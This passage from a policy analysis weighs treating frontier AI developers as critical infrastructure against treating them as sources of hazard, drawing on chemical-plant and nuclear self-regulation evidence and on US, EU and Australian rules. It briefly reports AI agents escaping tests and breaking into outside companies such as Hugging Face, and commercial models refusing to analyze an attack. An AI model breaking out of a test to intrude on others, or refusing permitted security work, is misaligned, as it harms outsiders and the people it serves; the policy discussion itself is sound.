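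In two of the group's other examples, the AI industry looks more like the source of the problem. The group lists Shenzhen University's use of advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud among cases of adversaries targeting or using AI infrastructure. But the chips were available through a commercial service, so the university did not need to attack Amazon. The group also warns that large data centers might disconnect from the grid at once during a disturbance, and that the sudden drop in demand could destabilize a region's power supply. It presents this as a threat to AI services, although other people in the region could lose power too.

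### Developers as defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 large organizations early access to Mythos. In the model's first month, 10,000 flaws were found. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a year earlier, AI models had been finding such flaws in single or double digits. It also reports that Anthropic hired security contractors to check every bug report, which makes the count more credible than a model's unchecked claims.

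When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it planned to use its Daybreak program to widen access and loosen the restrictions on security work. This could help with the problem Hugging Face faced when commercial models refused to analyze the attack on the company.

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, also uses frontier models such as Mythos to tell defenders in government and industry which threats and repairs matter most, according to S&P Global (2026).

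The number of flaws found is a poor measure of the harm prevented. Attackers can use a flaw until someone repairs it, and they ignore most flaws. At the 1.4 percent rate seen for flaws disclosed in 2026, they would have used about 140 of the 10,000. Repairing those 140 could still be a large benefit, because one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organizations. But the true rate for these 10,000 might be much higher or lower, and the ones attackers would have found without AI are probably not a random sample.

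How far this work answers the argument depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If another company would soon have released an equally capable model to everyone, Glasswing gave defenders a head start they would not otherwise have had. If Anthropic developed these abilities years before anyone else would have, Glasswing partly repairs a problem that Anthropic helped create.

Of Mussington's two examples, the Chrome flaws suggest that the skill was spreading anyway, but the Firefox test suggests that Anthropic made some of the danger arrive sooner.

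Defensive work also does little to change a developer's other incentives. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month as the earliest known case of its models breaking into an outside company during a test. Helping 50 organizations find flaws did not make that test safer, and the company that was broken into may not have been one of the 50. Glasswing shows that a developer can do a great deal of good for outsiders, which is a reason for government to work with it, but not that the developer takes enough care in its own tests.

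### The campaign for designation

Supporters of designation mostly cite the dangers to developers and data centers. On April 29, 2026, the House subcommittee responsible for infrastructure protection held a hearing on data centers, telecommunications and satellites. According to ClearanceJobs, its chairman, Representative Andy Ogles, complained that the current system does not make clear which agency should understand the risks to data centers, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack.

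Montgomery asked Congress to make space systems the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, but for data centers he wanted CISA only to explain where they fit. Data centers already belong partly to the information technology sector and partly to the communications sector. He said that designating space was "not about regulating the industry" but about organizing the government's support for it.

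Some security companies doubted that a new label would achieve much by itself. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington tends to call things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect" them. Matt Wyckhouse of Finite State wanted operators to produce evidence about the technology in their data centers, including its origin and any known weaknesses. Firms that sell security services may gain from such requirements, but Krell's complaint is consistent with CISA's record in the older sectors.

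In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much broader AI sector that would include frontier developers, data centers, chip manufacturers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It gives three main reasons:

- **Dependence:** Government and industry increasingly rely on AI. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week, and the military has used AI to help choose targets in Iran.
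- **Concentration:** A few companies build the models on which many other systems run, so tampering with one model could affect all of them.
- **Lack of oversight:** No agency has authority over the AI sector's risks on the scale the group thinks necessary.

The claim about dependence is probably stronger now than the group's figures suggest, because AI use has grown since those surveys. But people can use AI often and still be able to work without it. The group itself cites a 2025 study in which 60 percent of organizations had evaluated generative AI tools built for businesses, but only 5 percent had put them into production.

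The lack of oversight matters because CISA's third test for a new sector is whether existing governance fails to manage its risks. The group contrasts AI with space systems and the bioeconomy, which the Biden administration considered and rejected as new sectors in 2024. Officials thought the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough, whereas AI has unusual ones such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data. But they rejected space partly because it was already embedded in many other sectors. The group describes AI in much the same way, so this objection could count against its proposal.

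The group proposes duties for AI companies as well as help. It wants designation to bring the companies under CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law. It also wants Congress to direct CISA to audit the physical, computer and personnel security of AI data centers, then develop enforceable standards with the companies. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share their findings with industry where the law allows. The lead agency would also help speed up construction, for example through faster permits.

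The security standards are the best part of this proposal because they could correct a developer's weak incentive to protect other people from the harm that theft of its model could cause. The reporting duty would add less than it seems, since CIRCIA covers incidents a company experiences, not those it causes elsewhere. The group also suggests classifying AI systems partly by their potential effect on human health and safety. Officials would then have to consider what a system might do to outsiders, but the stated purpose of the classification is to decide which companies belong to the sector and how to reduce their vulnerabilities.

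The timing could also favor the companies. The president can designate a sector by signing a memorandum, after which its members can receive federal help, but audits and enforceable standards would depend on Congress. Companies could therefore receive help years before the most important duties apply to them, or without those duties ever applying. Congress could prevent this by making the most valuable services conditional on meeting the standards.

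Two former officials expect some kind of designation regardless. One of them, Matt Hayden, told CyberScoop that the government would one day treat at least frontier models as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or within existing ones. He also predicted a fight over which agency would lead the effort, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI policy under President Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers CISA because it already coordinates across departments.

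Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data center operators, as critical infrastructure. But he warned CyberScoop against simply telling a new AI sector to work like the existing sixteen, which he said are "all over the place" in how they function. His prediction doesn't show that designation would make anyone safer.

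The administration does not appear to have taken a public position on a new AI sector. Its memorandum on distillation and its use of Mythos in Gold Eagle suggest it wants to protect developers and work with them. But according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has said the agency is moving away from broad sectors and toward the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose disruption would do the most damage. That approach could protect a few important data centers or companies without a new sector. It would direct help more precisely, but officials would still choose what to protect based on what the country would lose without it.

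CISA may also be too weak to do the job well. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that Jen Easterly, a former director, wants the agency to have the power to work with frontier developers. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said in the same article that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to contribute to policy discussions as it normally would. Montgomery testified that the division that works with outside partners had reportedly lost as much as 95 percent of its staff. CISA has since started hiring again, but a new sector would need the kind of expertise the agency lost.

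### Would designation help companies watch their critics?

In November 2026, Boguslaw raised a different objection in the American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. His unnamed sources said that designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of people who criticize AI, and would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share information about American citizens. In another article, Boguslaw argued that it would also encourage companies to influence which people and groups the agencies regard as threats.

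Boguslaw (2026) has some evidence that companies already watch their opponents. An Anthropic job posting for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the "global threats" to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. In a podcast, one of the company's security managers described getting an hour's warning that protesters had moved up a demonstration, which let an executive take another route. Boguslaw also found that private intelligence firms used the language of counterterrorism to describe widespread opposition to data centers in reports for companies and government.

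Police intelligence centers have also issued warnings. SOFX quotes one center in western Pennsylvania as saying that environmental extremists, among others, might target data centers. Another in northern Virginia reported that violent anti-government extremists had already done some planning against them.

Companies need some protection from violence. Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper he had been joking, but a company could reasonably take such a message seriously. Changing an executive's route to avoid a protest also doesn't harm the protesters.

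All of this happened without designation, so it is unclear how much designation would add. Americans for Responsible Innovation does not ask for surveillance of critics, and the claim that surveillance would be the main effect rests on unnamed sources. The 2015 information-sharing Act also does not seem to help companies much here, because it protects the exchange of technical details about cyber threats, which would not include a list of protest organizers. The more plausible danger is that regular contact with federal agencies would give companies more chances to describe lawful opposition as a threat to infrastructure.

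This matters for the argument about hazard because public opposition gives a developer one reason not to endanger other people. Protesters can hurt its reputation, delay its data centers and persuade legislators to regulate it. A developer that can have its critics treated as security threats may escape some of this pressure and then have less reason to be careful. A designation order could reduce this risk by forbidding officials to collect or share information about lawful protest, while still allowing warnings about violence.

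### Both target and vector in Australia

In December 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors sent its government a proposal, *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, for a review of the country's Security of Critical Infrastructure (SOCI) Act. The proposal calls large AI facilities both "target and vector", meaning that they can suffer harm and that people can use them to cause it.

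The submission illustrates this with two imaginary cases. In one, saboteurs disable a Tasmanian data center, and hospitals and banks lose the AI tools they depend on. In the other, a foreign customer rents computers in a Sydney data center, trains a model for cyberattacks and uses it against Australian banks. Investigators trace the attacks to the data center, but the operator doesn't know which customer is responsible. The government could not use the Act to give orders to either data center.

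Australian law covers a data center only if it "wholly or primarily" serves governments or other critical infrastructure and handles certain kinds of important data. A center that trains a general-purpose model for everybody probably fails the first condition. Good Ancestors thinks this would exclude the A$7 billion center that OpenAI and the data center company NEXTDC are planning in Sydney. It points to Singapore, which changed its law in 2024 to cover digital services whose disruption would affect many businesses, whoever those businesses are.

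Good Ancestors wants the Act to cover data centers that train or run widely used AI models. It also wants a way to cover the models themselves, with duties for developers and operators, because a data center's owner can't see or control all the risks of the models inside. The table compares this with the American proposal.

| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|
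| Who is covered | Developers, data centers, chipmakers and delivery platforms | Data centers first, with a path to cover models and their developers |
| Main duties | Incident reporting; enforceable security standards if Congress acts | Ownership disclosure, incident reporting and risk management programs |
| Powers in a crisis | Coordination, and possible intervention to secure supplies | Orders to a data center, for example to stop a customer's attack |

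The most important difference is the power to give orders, which would let the government stop a harmful activity inside a protected facility whether or not the owner was at fault. An American official who only offered help would need the owner's cooperation or authority under another law. The Australian proposal shows that a government can call something critical infrastructure and still treat it as a possible source of harm.

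But much of the submission concerns harm to the facility or tampering with what it produces. Good Ancestors wants companies to report incidents including security breaches, stolen models and poisoned training data. An attack on outsiders by agents during a developer's own test would not clearly count. Good Ancestors would leave developers' exact duties to be settled later, in consultation with industry and AI safety experts.

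OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare case shows why those details matter. If OpenAI ran that test on computers outside Australia, covering Australian data centers would not have produced an earlier warning. A duty on OpenAI might have, if it applied to tests abroad and required the company to report harm to others.

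## What does the record of chemical and nuclear plants show?

American chemical plants have long been both "target and vector", in the Australian phrase. Terrorists could use them as weapons, and they also leak, explode and pollute without being attacked. Chemicals are one of the country's sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, and the industry's main trade association has run its own safety program since 1989. Economists have compared companies inside and outside that program, which gives much better evidence about self-regulation than anything yet available for AI.

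### Two rules for the same plants

A tank of chlorine gas endangers people nearby whether a valve fails or a saboteur opens it. Congress assigned the risks of accident and sabotage to different agencies.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs its Risk Management Program under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act. The program applies to the owners and operators of "stationary sources", according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026). They must take steps to prevent accidental releases and to limit the effects on nearby communities. The program covers a plant because of what it could release, regardless of how much the country depends on its products.

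From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit, says the program classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held. These plants had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, background checks and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the department could order a plant to fix the problems they found.

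Both rules were compulsory, so a government that treats a company as a target doesn't have to rely on its goodwill. Compulsion did not end cooperation. Chemical companies told the GAO they had been able to discuss their weaknesses openly with their contacts at CISA "without fear of being sanctioned". Many of these relationships were long-standing, and the agency could punish companies until 2023. The GAO interviewed only six companies and three trade associations, all of which missed the help they used to get, but their account casts some doubt on the idea that companies are candid only with officials who have no power over them.

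The anti-terrorism standards lapsed on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew them, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). A chemical industry spokesman said in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* that the industry wanted to keep the program, and the news service 3E reports that trade association leaders have since pushed to revive it.

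The standards were still not back in force when the GAO reported in September 2026. Plant owners now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA offers them voluntary help, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. It can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk plants. Its draft assessment of the sector's dangers is on hold until the White House finishes reviewing Memorandum 22.

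Companies have also lost government checks of workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist, which they can't replace because they have no access to the list. Under the standards, the government checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on it. The GAO recommended a voluntary version of these checks, but the department rejected the idea. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security, so it is unclear how much protection the plants have lost.

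The EPA's rule has survived but keeps changing. The agency tightened it in 2017, loosened it in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024. In February 2026 the agency proposed loosening 14 parts of the rule. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that every version has drawn lawsuits from industry, states and environmental groups, and that many of the 2017 measures never took effect. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule before the end of the year.

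The industry asked Congress to keep the rule that protected plants from attackers, while some companies went to court over the accident rule, which protected people living nearby. This fits the earlier model of a firm's incentives, since an attack destroys the company's own property and much of the harm from a toxic cloud falls on other people. But the accident rule may also have been more expensive to follow.

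### When security and safety conflict

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act led the EPA to require plants to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people it could reach. Part of the purpose was to let neighbors see the danger and press companies to reduce it. When the EPA planned to put the estimates online, security officials warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access. People can still read the estimates in federal reading rooms and take notes, but can't take copies away.

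The restriction had a sensible purpose, although nobody can show that it prevented an attack. It also made it harder for residents to compare their local plant with safer ones, which reduced public pressure on companies. A detailed report on how an AI agent escaped from a test would pose the same problem, because it could help attackers as well as other developers and the public.

Preventing accidents and preventing attacks also called for different measures. Guards and fences make a chemical harder to attack but do nothing about a faulty valve. Switching to a less dangerous process can remove both risks. In the months after the September 2001 attacks, Washington's main sewage plant replaced its chlorine gas with a form of bleach, so neither an accident nor a terrorist could release a cloud of chlorine.

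A Senate bill introduced that autumn would have pushed other plants toward such changes, but chemical companies opposed it and it never became law. The 2006 law behind the anti-terrorism standards barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure, so officials could require adequate security but not a safer process.

The companies had a reasonable case. Their engineers know the processes better than officials do, and a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto roads and railways. The standards also rewarded safer processes indirectly, because a plant that held less of a dangerous chemical could drop off the high-risk list.

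The EPA's 2024 rule came closer to requiring safer processes by making some plants analyze the alternatives. The agency's current proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change this requirement and provisions on public information. According to PolicyRisk's *EPA Pushes Common Sense for Chemical Risk Prevention* (2026), the EPA may rescind the requirement entirely and expects the proposal's largest savings to come from this part.

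### The industry's own program

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. In a chapter for the National Academies, Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

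The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

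*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that self-regulation might fail because an industry's shared reputation invites free riding and because companies with something to hide have the most to gain from joining. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study, had already identified such problems in the program.

King and Lenox tested these worries on 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, counting one pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with worse records were more likely to be members of the program, and members then improved more slowly than other companies. When they looked only at how the same company changed over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant.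 They therefore hesitated to say that the program worsened its members' performance, though they found no sign that it helped.

Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while companies outside the program began improving faster. A before-and-after comparison would have made the program look much more successful, because members' emissions fell in those ten years, and toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. An association that published only its members' progress could have claimed success without saying anything false.

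King and Lenox suggest that the chemical industry's program was protecting the industry's reputation more than the air. Fishermen who catch too many fish soon have none left, whereas a chemical company suffers from pollution mainly when the public notices. A trade association can therefore help its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. An association of AI developers would face the same temptation.

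### More pollution, fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join the program, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from other differences between companies. A firm with an unusually difficult pollution problem might join to get advice, which would make the program look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring.

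If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing has changed there. The economists could compare plants like this one with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. The method assumes that Dow doesn't also use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

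They applied this method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The exact size is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the final study found that the program reduced the average member's pollution.

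The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3 percent reduction. Serious accidents were those that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. This estimate is also shaky. A simpler method that matched similar plants found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the main result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

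Their explanation for the difference fits the earlier model well. A serious accident hurts a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and raises its insurance and legal costs, so the company bears a large share of the harm. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and regulations did not limit several of the chemicals involved. The companies belonged to the same program in the same years, and it apparently helped only where they already had reasons to improve.

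This is better evidence for the first premise of the argument about developers than the surveys of older partnerships, because it compares two kinds of harm within one program. It isn't conclusive, because managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, while cutting emissions often requires new equipment, so cost alone might explain the results. If incentives explain them instead, a safety program run by AI developers would probably be better at preventing theft of their models than break-ins at other companies.

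### Do outside inspectors help?

The association's early checks on its members were weak. In 1992, a campaign group telephoned 192 facilities in the program and asked nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association began sending reviewers from other companies in the industry. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to provide the information.

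The association approved certification by outside auditors in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. By October 2002 it had introduced outside verification for a new security program, according to the industry's reply to King and Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical companies therefore seem to have accepted outside checks on their security somewhat earlier than on their environmental management.

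Li and colleagues followed 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. They also found no significant benefit from membership itself in these later years, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

Pollution seems to have responded differently. Li and colleagues cite a draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in which members cut their pollution after certification began by more than they had raised it in the program's early years. The two papers share two authors, so the draft is not independent support for Li and colleagues' results. Together, though, the results suggest that outside inspectors help most where companies have the least reason of their own to act. For frontier developers, that would mean auditing tests that could harm outsiders before auditing the physical security of data centers.

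### Publishing the numbers

Congress responded to Bhopal by requiring factories to disclose their toxic emissions to the public every year through the Toxics Release Inventory, launched in 1988. The rule doesn't limit those emissions. Disclosure was meant to lead neighbors, investors and customers to pressure the worst polluters, as The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains.

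Reported emissions have fallen considerably. Borst (2025) gives a total of 3.35 billion pounds for 2023, about a fifth less than a decade earlier but 10 percent more than in 2021. It is hard to tell how much of the long decline came from disclosure, because other rules and production methods also changed, and companies report their own numbers. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, says only that the inventory by itself "seemed to decrease" pollution.

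Releasing fewer pounds of chemicals may also do little for people's health. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states published the inventory's data on plants within their borders, factories released fewer pounds but the health risk hardly changed. This could happen if companies cut their heaviest emissions, which attract the worst publicity, but not their most toxic ones.

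A similar program for greenhouse gases makes it easier to isolate the effect of publication. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that industrial facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after their figures became public. Measuring emissions without publishing them did not seem to reduce them. Managers apparently compared their plants with rivals' plants and worried about future laws.

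But some companies moved their pollution to power plants that don't have to report it because they emit less than 25,000 tons a year. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) describes a study of companies that owned plants above and below this threshold. They cut emission rates at the plants that reported and raised them by 25 to 60 percent at the plants that did not. A disclosure rule for AI could have a similar effect if it covered public products but not internal tests, such as those during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

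The inventory also let outsiders test Responsible Care. King and Lenox used the inventory's data to check the association's claims, and note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A similar study of AI developers would be impossible at present, because nobody outside the companies has a full, comparable record of their incidents. A developer whose voluntary program works should want compulsory reporting, because it has no other convincing way to show that the program is better than its rivals'.

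### Why the nuclear institute did better

The most admired example of self-regulation comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and gives the results to the company's chief executive, but not to the public. In a 1994 book about the institute, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

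The institute's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note of such programs that when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time, there is nobody left to compare the members with. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. No American reactor has melted down since, but in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the regulator had caught.

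Even so, several conditions gave the institute a better chance than Responsible Care had. The most important was that a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had the power to close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute could be discreet with its members because they knew it could go to the commission if they ignored it.

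Nuclear utilities also had a stake in one another's safety. Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every reactor. Under federal law, if damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay for it, up to a limit. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the institute's evaluations into account.

The table compares these conditions with those in the chemical industry before outside certification and those facing frontier developers.

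| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies before 2005 | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that can close them down | Yes, through the operating license | Agencies enforced safety and pollution rules, but not the industry's codes | No federal license |
| Shared damage from one accident | Very high | High after Bhopal | Plausible but untested |
| Insurance that links companies | Strong | Mostly each company's own | None known |
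| Number of companies | A few dozen | About 130 to 160 members among 1,500 firms | About five |
| Competition | Limited by regulated prices | Normal | Intense |

Developers' one advantage is their small number, since five companies can watch one another more easily than 1,500 can. But a utility with a local monopoly could share a safety lesson without losing customers, whereas a developer that slows to improve its tests may lose ground to a rival. The lack of a regulator matters more. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article by King from the Tuck School of Business, concludes that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Without those, AI companies' voluntary commitments are closer to early Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute.

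### Is AI harm like pollution?

The chemical evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the harms are similar. Companies can measure factory emissions, which are more or less continuous and are a by-product that nobody wants. A government can therefore limit or tax the emissions and still let the factory sell its product. The worst harms from frontier AI may have none of these features.

Rare events are weak evidence of how careful a company is. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance for this reason. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed records of 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years to find a barely significant effect. Five developers would take more than 4,700 years to produce as many company-years. Small incidents are more frequent and easier to count, but nobody has shown that a developer with few of them is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

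AI harm also has no unit comparable to pounds of chemicals released. The EPA can rank arsenic above rubbing alcohol because toxicologists have studied both, but there is no agreed scale for comparing an agent that opens a forbidden website with one that reads private medical files. King and Lenox worried that members of Responsible Care might have seemed dirtier only because they reported more accurately. An AI developer that reports its incidents more accurately could likewise seem more harmful than its peers.

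The third and most serious difference is that a developer can't easily remove a model's ability to help attackers find software flaws without also removing its value to defenders, who use largely the same ability. A tax on that ability would therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit. The sewage plant in Washington, by contrast, could stop using chlorine gas and still clean the water.

This objection is much weaker for accidents during tests. No customer wants an agent to escape and break into another company, and a developer can isolate its test computers better without making the model less capable. Such escapes are a by-product, like factory waste. The comparison with polluters therefore fits the break-in at Hugging Face fairly well, though it is a poor fit for misuse by paying customers.

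The EPA's accident rule is a better model for rare disasters than its emissions inventory. A plant that holds enough of a dangerous chemical has to work out what could go wrong and how to prevent it, even if it has caused no measurable harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes something similar for frontier AI, based partly on the rules for nuclear power. Before releasing a model, a developer would write down its reasons for believing that the model doesn't threaten national security. It would then have to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakened one of those reasons. Officials could investigate and require every relevant developer to fix the problem.

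This definition avoids part of the measurement problem. If a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and an amateur uses the model to get halfway in, that weakens the claim. The developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the agents at Hugging Face, which were still in testing. He notes that the same approach could extend to models a company uses internally.

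An accident rule for AI would also need a threshold. The EPA can set one in pounds because chemists know roughly how much chlorine it takes to poison a neighborhood. Developers and regulators have to estimate how dangerous a model is by testing it, and some of the accidents in 2026 happened during those tests.

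## Are frontier developers now governed as partners or as sources of risk?

No accident rule of that kind applied to frontier developers in the United States in December 2026. Congress had passed none of the several bills before it. Developers instead dealt with voluntary agreements at the federal level, binding laws in a few states and in Europe, and some federal interventions that followed no published rule.

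To tell how a government treats a company, it helps to ask who writes the standard, who checks that the company meets it, what happens if it doesn't, and whether the public finds out. Whether the arrangement is officially voluntary reveals little. The EPA writes the accident rule for chemical plants, inspects the plants and can penalize their owners. In the early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, companies graded themselves against codes written by their own trade association.

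| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | CAISI and the developer | CAISI | No set consequence | Only if they choose to publish |
| Federal access to models before release (June 2026 order) | The National Security Agency (NSA), in secret | Federal agencies | None in the order, but export controls are possible | Not as a rule |
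| White House Accord (September 2026) | Each company | The company, an auditor it hires and its board | No set penalty | No known duty to publish |
| A company's own safety policy | The company | Mostly the company | Whatever the company decides | The policy is public, failures often are not |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on topics the law lists | The state | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | The policy is public, incident reports are confidential |
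| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with details in a code drafted by outside experts | The European Commission | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model | In part |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Congress, in general consumer law | The commission | Possible court case or settlement | Usually once there is a case |

California's law is binding, but developers write most of the standard they must meet. The government has taken harsher action against a developer alongside the voluntary federal access scheme than under any of the other arrangements.

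### Voluntary access and export controls

The oldest federal arrangement dates from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government body now called CAISI test major new models before and after release. CAISI can't stop a release. The agreements resemble cooperative defense in form, but CAISI is testing what the developers' products might do to other people, so it is assessing the developers as sources of hazard.

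On June 2, 2026, President Trump built on this cooperation with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Because the test covers only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify.

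Much of the order reads like critical infrastructure policy. It aims to harden computer systems against "external threats" and protect American inventions from thieves, and its section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. But the order does not address how developers run their own tests, which is where the break-in at Hugging Face began.

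The order also states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to Fable. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

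*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. The center leans left, but a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models.

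The legal basis for a true licensing system looks weak. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, the administration would need a statute to require permits, the order invokes none, and courts would quickly block an attempt to require permits without one. But export controls rest on a separate law, so officials can restrict a model without claiming a general power to license models.

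"Licensing" may also be too strong a word for one order against Anthropic and one request that OpenAI accepted, because a licensing system normally applies a known rule to every company. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which seems to fit the evidence better.

Officials reportedly finished the framework for early access in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

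The government has therefore been quick and forceful in treating developers as sources of hazard, but its approach may do little to make them careful. In the earlier model, a firm spends on care because carelessness will cost it money. A firm that doesn't know the standard can't tell what kind of care would avoid the penalty. If the penalty seems to depend on its relations with officials, it also has a reason to spend on lobbying.

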